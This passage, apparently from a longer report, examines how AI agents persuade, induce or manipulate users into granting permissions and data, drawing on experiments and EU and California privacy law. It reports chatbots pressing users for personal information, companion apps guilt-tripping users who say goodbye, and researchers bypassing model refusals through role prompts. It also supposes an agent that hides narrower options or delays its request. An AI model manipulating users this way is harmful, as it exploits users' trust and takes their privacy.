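### Persuasion, inducement and manipulation

An agent that gives true and relevant reasons is using rational persuasion. An agent that offers a free month is using inducement, which gives the user something extra to gain by agreeing. Manipulation is harder to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about the ethics of technology, define it as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides, such as a bias or a fear, without the person being aware of it. Suppose a developer built the travel agent to hold back its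 request until the last few minutes because people in a hurry tend to agree. Under their definition, that would be manipulation even if everything the agent wrote were true.

The definition has trouble with influence that people can see. A father who tells his daughter "after all I've done for you" is manipulating her, and she probably knows it. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a paper on overseeing persuasive chatbots, uses a definition by El-Sayed and colleagues that doesn't require secrecy. They say manipulation misrepresents facts and appeals to cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, while rational persuasion appeals to reason and sound arguments. Their definition can cover the father's guilt trip, but it risks covering too much, since a warning in red letters also relies on a mental shortcut.

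The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. An agent trained only to maximize the number of people who click "allow" would fit this description, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

One message can belong to more than one of these categories. The travel agent might write that the fare expires in four minutes and that it will waive the booking fee for anyone who grants standing permission. The deadline is a reason to hurry, and the fee waiver is an inducement. The message may also be manipulative, depending on why it arrived so late, but the user can't tell why from the message itself.

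### Chatbots told to collect personal information

The closest experiment to an agent pressing for data is a randomised trial with 502 people. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, wrote four sets of instructions and ran each on three openly available language models. Participants chatted with one of the resulting twelve chatbots about whatever they liked, and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards. The instructions were as follows:

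- The benign chatbots had ordinary instructions to converse.
- The direct chatbots had to ask for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbots had to help with the user's request first and then ask.
- The reciprocal chatbots also had to show empathy, share short stories about other people's experiences and promise confidentiality.

All the models refused plain instructions to collect personal details, so the researchers got around this by giving them roles such as "detective".

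The benign chatbots collected almost no information about most participants. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, but people found them intrusive and often lied to them. In a sample the researchers checked, 40 people had demonstrably given false details, of whom 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and four to a reciprocal one. The reciprocal chatbots collected less than the other two types that pressed for information, but far more than the benign ones. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones. One participant said a reciprocal chatbot's polite and kind manner "gave me some reassurance, so I didn't really mind".

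Giving people something useful before asking for data didn't yield more of it than asking directly. This is only weak evidence that incentives add little, because about half of the direct chatbots also helped with requests before asking, without being told to.

The researchers also gave 50 new participants a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for their details. Only 24 per cent filled in anything, and the three people who completed every field all gave false information. In the chats, 97.5 per cent of people who used the largest model's user-benefit version disclosed something, as did 93 per cent of those who used its reciprocal version. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of conversation, because Zhan and colleagues compared the form with their two most successful chatbots, let people skip the whole form with one click, and counted any stray detail in a chat as disclosure.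 The benign chatbots drew out little through conversation alone, so most of the difference came from instructing the other chatbots to press for details.

Telling a chatbot about a job or a hobby is also a much smaller step than giving an agent access to a mailbox. People can leave out or falsify details in a conversation, as many did in this trial, but an agent with mailbox access reads the actual messages.

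### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Some commercial chatbots pressure people even when no researcher has told them to. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps that offer friendship, romance or support. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

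The researchers coded 37.4 per cent of replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, others said they needed the user, and a few wrote as if they were physically holding on to the user. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

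De Freitas and colleagues don't know why the five apps behaved this way. The companies may have instructed their models to keep people talking, or training may have produced the behavior. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so how those characters were written may also explain some of the replies.

The researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers had scripted the companion's reply, so any pressure to stay came from them. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the companion said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. That reply practically requires an answer, which helps explain why it had the largest effect, but replies that used guilt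 or complained about leaving early also kept people longer than the neutral farewell did.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in reply to the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they were polite about it. One participant reassured the companion that "You have been more than enough". In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

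In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated a fictional company. The reply in which the companion wouldn't let the user go made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others. The curiosity hook had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. When Luguri and Strahilevitz tested manipulative design, they similarly found that mild pressure worked well and caused little backlash. An agent could use the curiosity hook to reopen a refused request by telling a departing user that it has noticed something about their fare.

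### How much a conversation adds

These companions tried to keep people talking, whereas an agent seeking a permission has to change a person's decision. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on how well models persuade people. It involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom chatted about a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. The researchers then measured agreement with that position on a 100-point scale and compared these participants with people who had no such conversation.

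Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5, a difference of three to four points. Personalising the conversation using people's initial opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive.

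So an agent's main advantage over a fixed prompt may be that it can answer any objection, and its information about the user's personality may matter less. But the models in this study had information only about people's opinions, not about their deadlines. An AI travel agent has details such as when the fare expires and that the wedding is on Saturday, and these could matter far more than the user's age or political party.

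An automated check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. For a newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information in its arguments. The researchers also trained a scoring model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

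AI models can persuade people to give away money as well as change their political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for donating, and compared it with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

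In the same project, models changed political opinions more than champion debaters did. The lead disappeared when the researchers made a model write at the length and speed of a human, which suggests that the lead came from how much the model wrote. An agent that had to make its request in one short message and then wait would lose much of this advantage.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give. This fading protects users less when they grant a standing permission, because the agent only has to persuade them once, and "always allow" stays in force after the persuasion has worn off.

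Shopping is even closer to what agents do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How people met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search results that listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
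| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The labels reduced its influence by less than six points, which chance could explain. Hiding the intention to persuade reduced the chatbot's success by about a third, but only 14.6 per cent of people in that group reported any bias.

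Salvi and colleagues tested a chatbot that openly told people it was promoting some books, and most people still chose one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that manipulation must be hidden. The researchers also offered everyone $1 to give up their book, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they then learned which books were sponsored and got the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, even in the group that had seen the labels all along.

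### Trust and the law of undue influence

In countries whose law descends from England's, courts use the term "undue influence" for a problem in relationships of trust, whereas bioethicists use it for their worry about large rewards. People who trust and depend on someone may go along with that person's wishes without any threat or lie, and it is very hard to prove afterwards what happened in private. So if there was a relationship of trust and the transaction looks suspicious, many courts presume undue influence. The stronger party then has to prove that the weaker one decided freely, often by showing that the weaker party had independent advice. If that fails, the court can undo the transaction.

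In the English case of *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave it her property. Its rules stopped her from seeking outside advice without the superior's permission. The judges thought the presumption of undue influence applied even though nobody had behaved badly. She still lost, because she had waited years after leaving before asking for the property back.

Some users may have a similar relationship with an agent. Suppose an isolated older man has an agent that manages his bills, prescriptions and appointments. It has as much information about his affairs as a carer would, he relies on it every day, and nobody else sees their conversations. If he grants it authority over all future purchases when he only wanted a train ticket, a court could reasonably ask for an explanation. He probably had no independent advice either, since he goes to the agent for advice.

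The comparison fits most other people poorly. Someone who books two flights a year through an app can ask a friend or try another app, and liking a chatbot isn't the kind of trust the doctrine protects. The law also treats software as a tool, so the user would have to show a relationship of trust with the developer, a company they may hardly think about.

Independent advice is still useful. The maker of the phone's operating system could explain the request in its own words, or a second model could check the conversation for pressure. *LLM Wardens* proposes this kind of third-party oversight, in which a "warden" protects users from manipulation but leaves the decision to them.

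### The case for a duty of loyalty

Undue influence provides a remedy after the event, while a duty of loyalty would establish beforehand whose interests a company's agents must serve. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that companies that develop or deploy agents should owe this duty to users in high-stakes areas, starting with healthcare and finance. Within the task the user has delegated, the company would have to act in the user's best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would fall on companies because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Legislators would probably have to create the duty, because existing agency law applies only when the user has direct control over what the agent does.

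Their proposal has four parts, which would affect the travel agent in different ways:

1. The company would disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee from an airline.
2. It would not let the agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests. The brief's example is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.
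3. It would use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else, such as training a model.
4. It would obtain the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions. If legislators included large payments, a single standing permission could not cover them.

Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough. It helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to, and a user can't see the options an agent leaves out. The experiment with sponsored books supports their view, because labels and a warning barely changed what people chose.

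The brief is mainly about agents that steer purchases, but its reasoning also applies to agents that steer users towards granting permissions, because a permission can be worth money to the developer too. This leaves a gap in the third part of the proposal. A company needs informed consent to train on a user's messages, and its agent will probably be the one to ask, with the same control over timing and supply of arguments. A duty of loyalty would have to cover how the agent asks as well as what the company does with the answer.

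### When the offer is good advice

A developer could reply that the agent's offer is often accurate advice. Muse could not have found Bob Lindsey's $54 refund without reading his inbox. An agent that didn't mention such a benefit, to avoid seeming pushy, would serve its user badly, and a loyal human assistant would mention it. The experiments partly support this reply. Models were most persuasive when they supplied information, most of their claims were accurate, and few people regretted their choice of book after learning that a chatbot had promoted it.

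People are poor judges of whether a persuasive model is telling them the truth. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Accurate advice can also mislead by leaving things out. The travel agent might list five real benefits of connecting a mailbox without mentioning that forwarding two receipts would be enough.

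A doctor who earns a commission on a treatment can still give correct advice, but the patient can't be sure the doctor would have told them if a cheaper treatment, or none, were better. Likewise, it matters whether an agent would give the same advice if its developer gained nothing from the permission. In the booking example, a disinterested agent would tell the user that it needs authority for this ticket only, and that standing permission would save them a step next time but would also let it buy something they don't want. It would tell them this at the start of the conversation, before the fare was about to expire.

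## Can a freely accepted offer still be unfair?

Suppose the travel agent acts like a disinterested adviser, explaining early in the conversation what it could do with a mailbox connection and what could go wrong, and then offers a free month in return for the connection. A user who has time to think and could easily book elsewhere accepts. Nobody has coerced, rushed or misled this person. A critic could still object that the developer paid too little, that mostly poorer people take such offers, or that the mailbox contains other people's emails. Better consent would help with the first objection but do almost nothing about the last.

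### The case for paying people

People sell their labour every day, often to employers they don't much like, and few of us think the wage makes the job suspect. In *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch find it odd that payment in medical research is seen as a necessary evil by comparison. They point out that in other settings, taking goods or services without paying is theft unless they were meant as a gift.

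The same argument applies to data. Users give a developer something valuable when it trains its next model on their conversations. A rule against rewards would still let the developer ask users for the conversations, but would stop it from offering them anything in return.

Such a rule would also be paternalistic, meaning that it would restrict people's choices for their own good. A programmer whose code is already public gives up very little by taking Meta's discount for sharing data. If a regulator banned the discount to protect programmers in general, this programmer would lose a saving of more than 90 per cent for little benefit.

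Ethics committees that worry about payment in research often respond by lowering it. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter with 64 signatories, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) call this unfair. They write that underpayment is far more common and more troubling than overpayment, and that money rarely distorts the judgement of competent adults. The claim about underpayment is expert opinion, since the letter gives no count of underpaid studies. The claim about judgement has support from Jerry Menikoff, who in 2022 headed the US office that oversees research on human subjects and said that payment "almost never" amounts to undue influence.

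According to the letter, a committee that doubts whether volunteers' consent is informed or voluntary should improve the consent process without changing the payment. The same advice applies to permissions, because removing the incentive doesn't make a dangerous permission safer.

### What the payment is for

Largent and her co-authors separate three functions of payment, which *Fair payment and just benefits to enhance diversity in clinical research* also uses as its categories. Each has a rough equivalent for AI agents:

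- Reimbursement covers expenses. If an agent's safety checks use up part of a customer's allowance, the developer could give that part back.
- Compensation is for time and effort. A user might spend an hour correcting the agent's mistakes so that the developer can train on the corrections.
- An incentive encourages people to join or stay. The free month for connecting a mailbox is an incentive, since connecting it costs no money and takes a few seconds.

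Różyńska (2022), in *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants*, objects that this scheme mixes two criteria. It defines reimbursement and compensation by the payment's effect on a participant's finances, but incentives by the researcher's intent. She prefers to classify payments by whether they leave the participant with a net gain. A payment that does is either a reward, which should match the value of the contribution and the risk involved, or a price, which supply and demand determine.

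By her test, the free month is a price, because everyone gets the same month whether their mailbox holds a few newsletters or twenty years of letters. A reward would have to be larger for the person with twenty years of letters, who contributes more and risks more. *Payment in challenge studies* similarly proposes paying medical volunteers extra for the risk they take. A developer would find this hard to copy, because it can't estimate the risk without first looking through the mailbox.

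### Exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. Wertheimer, whose theory of coercion depends on people's rights, also wrote an influential book on exploitation. He pointed out that an exploited person can end up better off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is much better off with the water than without it, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

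A fair price is hard to define, and splitting the gain equally can give the wrong answer. Suppose access to a mailbox is worth $300 a year to a developer, the user would grant it for anything above $5, and the developer offers a free month worth $20. The user gains $15 and the developer $280, which looks lopsided, and an equal split would pay the user about $150. But in the desert case, if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9 per cent of the gain from the sale, so by the equal-split standard the hiker is exploiting the seller.

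Wertheimer proposed instead that a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market where neither side was ignorant or under undue pressure. Nobody knows what access to a mailbox would sell for in such a market. Most users don't know what it is worth to a developer, who has no reason to tell them. According to the encyclopedia, profiting from better information isn't always unfair; universities do it, for example. A developer can fairly know its own business better than its customers do, but it can't fairly deceive them by concealing that two forwarded receipts would have been enough.

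It is also puzzling how a deal that benefits both sides could be wrong. The developer doesn't have to offer anyone a free month. If it offered nothing, nobody would have a complaint, and the user prefers the deal to nothing. According to philosophers' nonworseness claim, a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if it is consensual, benefits both parties, harms nobody else, and either party was free to walk away.

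Most people who write about exploitation doubt this claim. One reply is that some duties begin only when people choose to deal with each other. An employer needn't hire anyone, but if it hires a man and a woman for the same job and pays the woman half as much because of her sex, she has a complaint even though she is better off than without a job. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that sweatshop owners must likewise pay a fair wage once they hire workers, although they had no obligation to employ anyone. David Faraci, in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends the view that such a deal can be wrong for the employer to make even when outsiders should not interfere with it.

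Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that if someone validly consents to unfair terms, those terms don't wrong them. His example is an old smartwatch with a fair price of about $75, which he gave to a neighbour. If he was free to sell it at that price or give it away, he asks, why couldn't he agree to sell it for an unfair $20? A critic might answer that a giver wants the other person to benefit, while someone who accepts a bad price would gladly take more. Ferguson replies that the buyer often can't tell which of these is true of the seller, so on the critic's view, whether the buyer did wrong would be a matter of luck.

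If he is right, a user who could give an agent free access to a mailbox can also sell that access cheaply without being wronged. The underpaid woman is an awkward case for him, though he could say that discrimination is a separate wrong. But his argument protects only deals with valid consent, and he says that fraud, threats and pressure that interferes with deliberation invalidate consent. People usually obtain unfair terms in these same ways. If a developer gets access to a whole mailbox for $20 because its agent hid the narrower option, that concealment makes the deal exploitative and the consent defective. If the user knows about the receipts and still prefers the free month, there is little left to object to, especially when refusing is so easy.

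Even a wrongful deal may not justify a ban. The encyclopedia describes two arguments for interfering with deals that benefit both sides. The first is mildly paternalistic and applies to people who know that an offer is better than nothing but don't know that better ones exist. Requiring the agent to mention the narrower option would help them without removing the free month. The second is strategic, since a ban might lead to better terms. If a developer with no serious rivals couldn't require mailbox access in exchange for the free month, it might give the month away or ask for less access. A developer in a competitive market couldn't afford better terms and would probably withdraw the offer.

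### When privacy costs money

Someone who can easily afford $20 can turn down the free month and keep their mail private, while someone who can't is more likely to connect the mailbox. If many services make such offers, privacy becomes something mainly better-off people have.

The same thing happens in medical research. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes "ethics dumping", in which researchers keep payments low by working in places where people have few other sources of cash. Abadie and colleagues argue that caps on payment leave researchers recruiting the people who most need money. Like Largent and colleagues, they would therefore pay participants more, so that the payment is fair to poorer volunteers and attracts others as well.

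This remedy works less well for software. A person who declines to join a trial pays nothing, but a programmer who declines to share data with Meta pays the much higher standard price. A larger discount therefore also makes refusing more expensive. That may be harmless if the standard price is what Meta would have charged anyway. But if a developer raises its standard price to make the discount look good, people who want privacy are paying a penalty for it, and an outsider can rarely tell which has happened. The European dispute over paying for privacy raises the same difficulty. A cash payment, or a free month on top of an unchanged price, would avoid this problem.

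Banning rewards wouldn't make anyone less poor. The philosopher Allen Wood distinguishes between interfering with an exploitative exchange and giving vulnerable people the resources to refuse it. For an AI agent, the second approach could mean offering a basic version that anyone can afford and use without sharing data.

This objection is about how privacy is distributed across a society, which no single user's decision can change. It would remain even if consent were perfect, since a user with little money may fully understand the trade and be right to accept it without changing that distribution.

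### Other people's messages

The nonworseness claim covers only deals that harm nobody else. Connecting a mailbox may not qualify, because the user's consent doesn't cover the messages other people wrote.

A defender of these offers could reply that people often pass on what others tell them. A man who shows his wife a letter from his brother, or asks a secretary to sort his post, doesn't normally need the sender's permission. This argument is convincing when the agent reads the letter to find out when the brother's flight lands, but much less so when the developer keeps the letter, trains a model on it or uses it to estimate what the brother would pay for a ticket. The brother had no reason to expect any of that when he wrote to a relative.

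People can also lose privacy without anyone sharing what they wrote. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from people who resemble each other, so one person's data helps it predict another's behaviour. Economists call the effect on the second person an externality, a harm or benefit to someone outside the deal.

Suppose Anna and Ben are a couple. Knowing everything about one of them is worth $100 to the platform, and each values keeping that information private at $200. Their data is imperfect, so buying Anna's alone gives the platform half of what there is to know about her. The table applies the model's formulas first to a couple with unrelated tastes, then to one whose tastes have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean identical tastes.

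| | Unrelated tastes | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform learns about Anna from Ben's data alone | 0% | 40.5% |
| What it learns about each if both sell | 50% | 62.7% |
| Lowest price each accepts if the other sells | $100 | $44 |
| What the data from both is worth to the platform | $100 | $125 |
| What the platform pays for both | $200 | $89 |

If Anna's and Ben's tastes are unrelated, the platform would have to pay $200 for data worth $100, so it doesn't buy. This is the best outcome because Anna and Ben value their privacy more than the platform values the data. If their tastes are closely related, the platform buys from both and makes about $37. Anna and Ben each lose privacy they value at $125 and receive $44, so each ends up $81 worse off.

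Neither is being foolish. Once Ben sells, Anna has already lost $81 worth of privacy without being paid for it, and selling her own data costs her only another $44, which the price covers. In general, if v is the value a person puts on privacy and ρ is the correlation, the price each accepts is

price = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

The price falls as ρ rises, because people have less privacy left to protect. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy, although economists have often read it that way.

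The example depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' pessimistic assumption that, when more than one outcome is possible, the platform can bring about the one it prefers. At $44, Anna would do better to refuse if Ben also refused, so two people who trusted each other could turn the platform down and lose nothing. The assumption seems reasonable for millions of strangers, who can't easily coordinate, but less so for a couple.

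Correlations well below 0.9 can also do damage. In another of the paper's examples, ten people who care little about privacy always sell their data, and ten others value their privacy more than the platform values their data. If the second group values privacy at five times what the data is worth to the platform, the paper's condition implies that a correlation of just 0.08 between the groups is enough to make the market as a whole do more harm than good. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. A competitive market with well-informed buyers and sellers could therefore still set too low a price for data, which undermines Wertheimer's test for exploitation.

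Everyone in the model knows exactly what they are selling and what others will do, so better-informed consent wouldn't help. The problem is even clearer with email. If Ben has connected his mailbox, the agent can already read everything Anna has sent him, so her refusal protects only her emails to other people.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an intermediary that processes each person's data before the platform gets it, removing the part that reveals something about others. A travel agent could do some of this by having software on the user's phone send only the airline receipts.

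Sharing one person's data can help other people as well as harm them. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a firm, such as a retailer, that passes a customer's record to a second seller, such as an insurer. The insurer uses the record to revise its estimate of what similar customers will pay, so some of them are charged more than they would have been and others less. In this model, letting each customer veto the use of someone else's record in setting her own price works better than a ban or no rule, because those who would gain can agree and those who would lose can refuse.

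Sun's proposal concerns how a firm uses a record, so it is more practical for mailboxes than asking every correspondent for permission to read their messages. The brother couldn't stop a relative's agent from finding his arrival time, but he could refuse to let the developer use his letter to set the fare it offers him. A developer could respect that choice without contacting him if it used other people's messages only for the task its user requested.

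## What do laws and platform rules say about rewards for access?

Legislators wrote the privacy laws that now apply to these offers without AI agents in mind. In the European Union, the main question is whether the user could have refused without losing out. California lets companies pay for personal data if the payment is reasonably related to the data's value to them. Apple's platform rules forbid some rewards that both legal systems would probably allow.

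### Freely given consent in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to have at least one of six legal grounds for using personal data. One of these is consent, which Article 4(11) defines as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, through a statement or a clear action. The law has two main tests for whether consent is freely given.

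The detriment test comes from Recital 42 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles. Consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". The conditionality test comes from Article 7(4), which requires authorities to take "utmost account" of whether a company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Under Recital 43, they should presume that such consent isn't free. It also casts doubt on consent when one side has far more power, or when a company bundles separate uses of data into one request for consent.

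The European Data Protection Board, where national privacy regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, gave examples in its 2020 guidelines on consent. A photo-editing app that works only if users share their location for advertising fails the conditionality test, because photo editing doesn't require location. Another app asks for movement data it doesn't need and works less well once the user withdraws consent. The Board counts this as detriment and concludes that the consent was never valid. But a fashion retailer may offer tailored discounts to customers who share their shopping preferences, because those who withdraw consent still get the general discounts and lose only a permissible incentive.

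Both the app's user and the retailer's customer lose something by withdrawing consent, but the Board treats them differently because it compares each outcome with the ordinary service. Philosophers use a similar baseline to tell threats from offers. A reward for consent can therefore be lawful in Europe, but the company must show that people were free to refuse it. This test is weak because the company also decides what the ordinary service includes.

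Companies don't need consent for data they must use to perform a contract with the user, which covers much of what an agent does. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the use must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. If an agent could find a refund from two forwarded receipts, its developer would struggle to defend reading the whole mailbox as necessary for the contract.

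### Paying for privacy

A company can try to satisfy the conditionality test by selling a version of its service that uses less data. The judges seemed to invite this in their 2023 judgment. The case arose from a German order that stopped Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. The judges held that Meta's dominance of social media did not by itself make consent invalid but was an important factor. Users also had to be able to refuse particular uses of their data without leaving the service, so Meta had to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

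From November 2023, Meta offered Europeans a choice between letting Facebook and Instagram use their data for advertising and paying for a version without ads, which cost at least €10 a month according to Fortune (2024). Several national regulators had accepted similar choices on newspaper websites, and social networks also need revenue. But leaving Facebook is harder than switching newspapers, because users can't take their friends with them.

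In an April 2024 opinion on large platforms, the European Data Protection Board concluded that in most cases users don't give valid consent if their only choices are to pay or accept behavioural advertising. It urged platforms to consider a free third option, with advertising that uses little or no personal data. The Board did not ban fees, but it said a fee must not be so high that people feel they have no choice. It also warned against turning data protection into a feature that people have to pay for.

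The European Commission then acted under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, which applies to a few very large companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) explains that a gatekeeper needs consent that meets the GDPR standard before it can use people's data from third parties for advertising. It must also offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, the Commission reasoned that Meta effectively coerced consent because it had no equivalent free alternative, and that its fee was high enough to leave users without a meaningful choice. Most philosophers of coercion would hesitate to call this coercion, since it isn't obvious that Meta owed anyone a free social network.

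The decision covers only March to November 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*. Meta then added a free option with "less personalised" ads, some of which interrupt browsing. In December 2025 it committed to offering a clearer choice from January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). The Commission planned to collect evidence on how many people used the new option. Meta kept selling the ad-free version, according to heise online's *DMA*.

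BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, tested the January 2026 version of Meta's ad choices and found it better but still unlawful. Users first choose between ads and no ads, and only those who accept ads learn that they can choose less personalised ones. An earlier version told users that they were "all set" after the first choice, and BEUC suspects that most never reached the second. Meta has removed that screen but carries over users' earlier settings, which the screen helped to produce. For most users, that setting is probably full personalisation.

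The ad breaks are the closest parallel to an agent withholding service. BEUC argues that having less data about someone doesn't require Meta to interrupt them. Under joint guidance from the Commission and the Board, which BEUC quotes, the alternative should not differ in "performance, experience and conditions of access". Meta could reply that less targeted ads earn less, so it has to show them more forcefully. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the guidance. BEUC is a campaigning organisation and its analysis has no legal force. In March 2026 it was still urging the Commission to impose periodic penalties. By then, Germany's highest civil court had asked the Court of Justice whether a company misleads people by advertising a service as free when it makes money from their data.

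Most agent developers are not gatekeepers, and the Board's 2024 opinion is about large platforms. For a small company with many rivals, a paid version that uses less data may well be lawful in Europe. Nobody has settled what an appropriate fee would be. Meta cut its web price to €5.99 a month in November 2024, but the Commission's decision covered the period before that and did not name an acceptable price.

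### What California allows

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers larger businesses, allows companies to pay people or offer them other "financial incentives" to collect, keep, sell or share their personal information (Civil Code section 1798.125). A company may also charge a different price or provide a different quality of service if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business.

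The company must describe the incentive's terms in advance and get the person to opt in, and the person can leave at any time. If they refuse, the company must wait at least 12 months before asking again. Agreement obtained through manipulative design doesn't count as consent, and neither does closing a window. The law also forbids incentives that are "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious", but doesn't define any of those words. A court deciding whether an incentive was coercive would face the same dispute over rights and alternatives as the philosophers.

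The limit based on value is more definite. State regulations require the company to make a good-faith estimate of what the data is worth, document its method, and publish the estimate and an explanation of how the incentive relates to it. A company that can't do this is not allowed to offer the incentive. Companies can choose among several methods for the estimate, including average value, marginal value, revenue and profit.

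Suppose 100,000 people have connected their mailboxes to the AI travel agent. Over a year, their mail brings the developer $3 million in extra commissions, because the agent can tell which hotels they like. Storing and securing the mail costs $1.2 million. The last 10,000 people to connect add only $50,000 to the year's profit, because the developer can already guess most of their tastes from other people's mail.

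| Method | Calculation | Value per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue | $3,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | $30 |
| Average profit | ($3,000,000 − $1,200,000) ÷ 100,000 | $18 |
| Marginal profit | $50,000 ÷ 10,000 | $5 |

The free month normally sells for $20, which is well below the average revenue and close to the average profit, but four times the marginal profit. The developer could defend the offer with either average, or by pointing out that people usually stay connected for several years, since the regulations don't fix a period.

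The limit matters more if the developer charges people for refusing. If the agent is free for people who connect a mailbox and costs everyone else $20 a month, those who refuse pay $240 a year to withhold data worth $30 at most. The regulations include a similar example, in which a music service has a free version and a $5-a-month version, and only paying customers can opt out of the sale of their data. This is discriminatory unless the $5 is reasonably related to the value of the data.

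Meta's discount for programmers would be an interesting test case to the extent that their prompts contain Californians' personal information. The discount on output alone is $4.05 per million tokens, so Meta would need a good-faith estimate that permission to train on that much traffic is worth about that amount.

California's formula measures only what the data is worth to the company. It leaves out the user's risk and the privacy of the people who wrote to them. It also does more to stop a company from paying too much than from paying too little. A free year worth $240 would be hard to justify on the figures in the table, though users would be better off with it than with a free month. Discouraging large rewards makes some sense if they cloud people's judgement, but the experiments on undue inducement give little support for that worry. The formula is easier to defend as a limit on how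 much people must pay for privacy.

### Cryptocurrency for iris scans

Regulators have looked most closely at rewards for data in the case of World, formerly Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. World is meant to give people a way to prove online that they are human. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the images into a numerical code, which World uses to check that the person hasn't signed up before. New members have received WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. The check needs the scan but not the payment, so the tokens are an attached reward.

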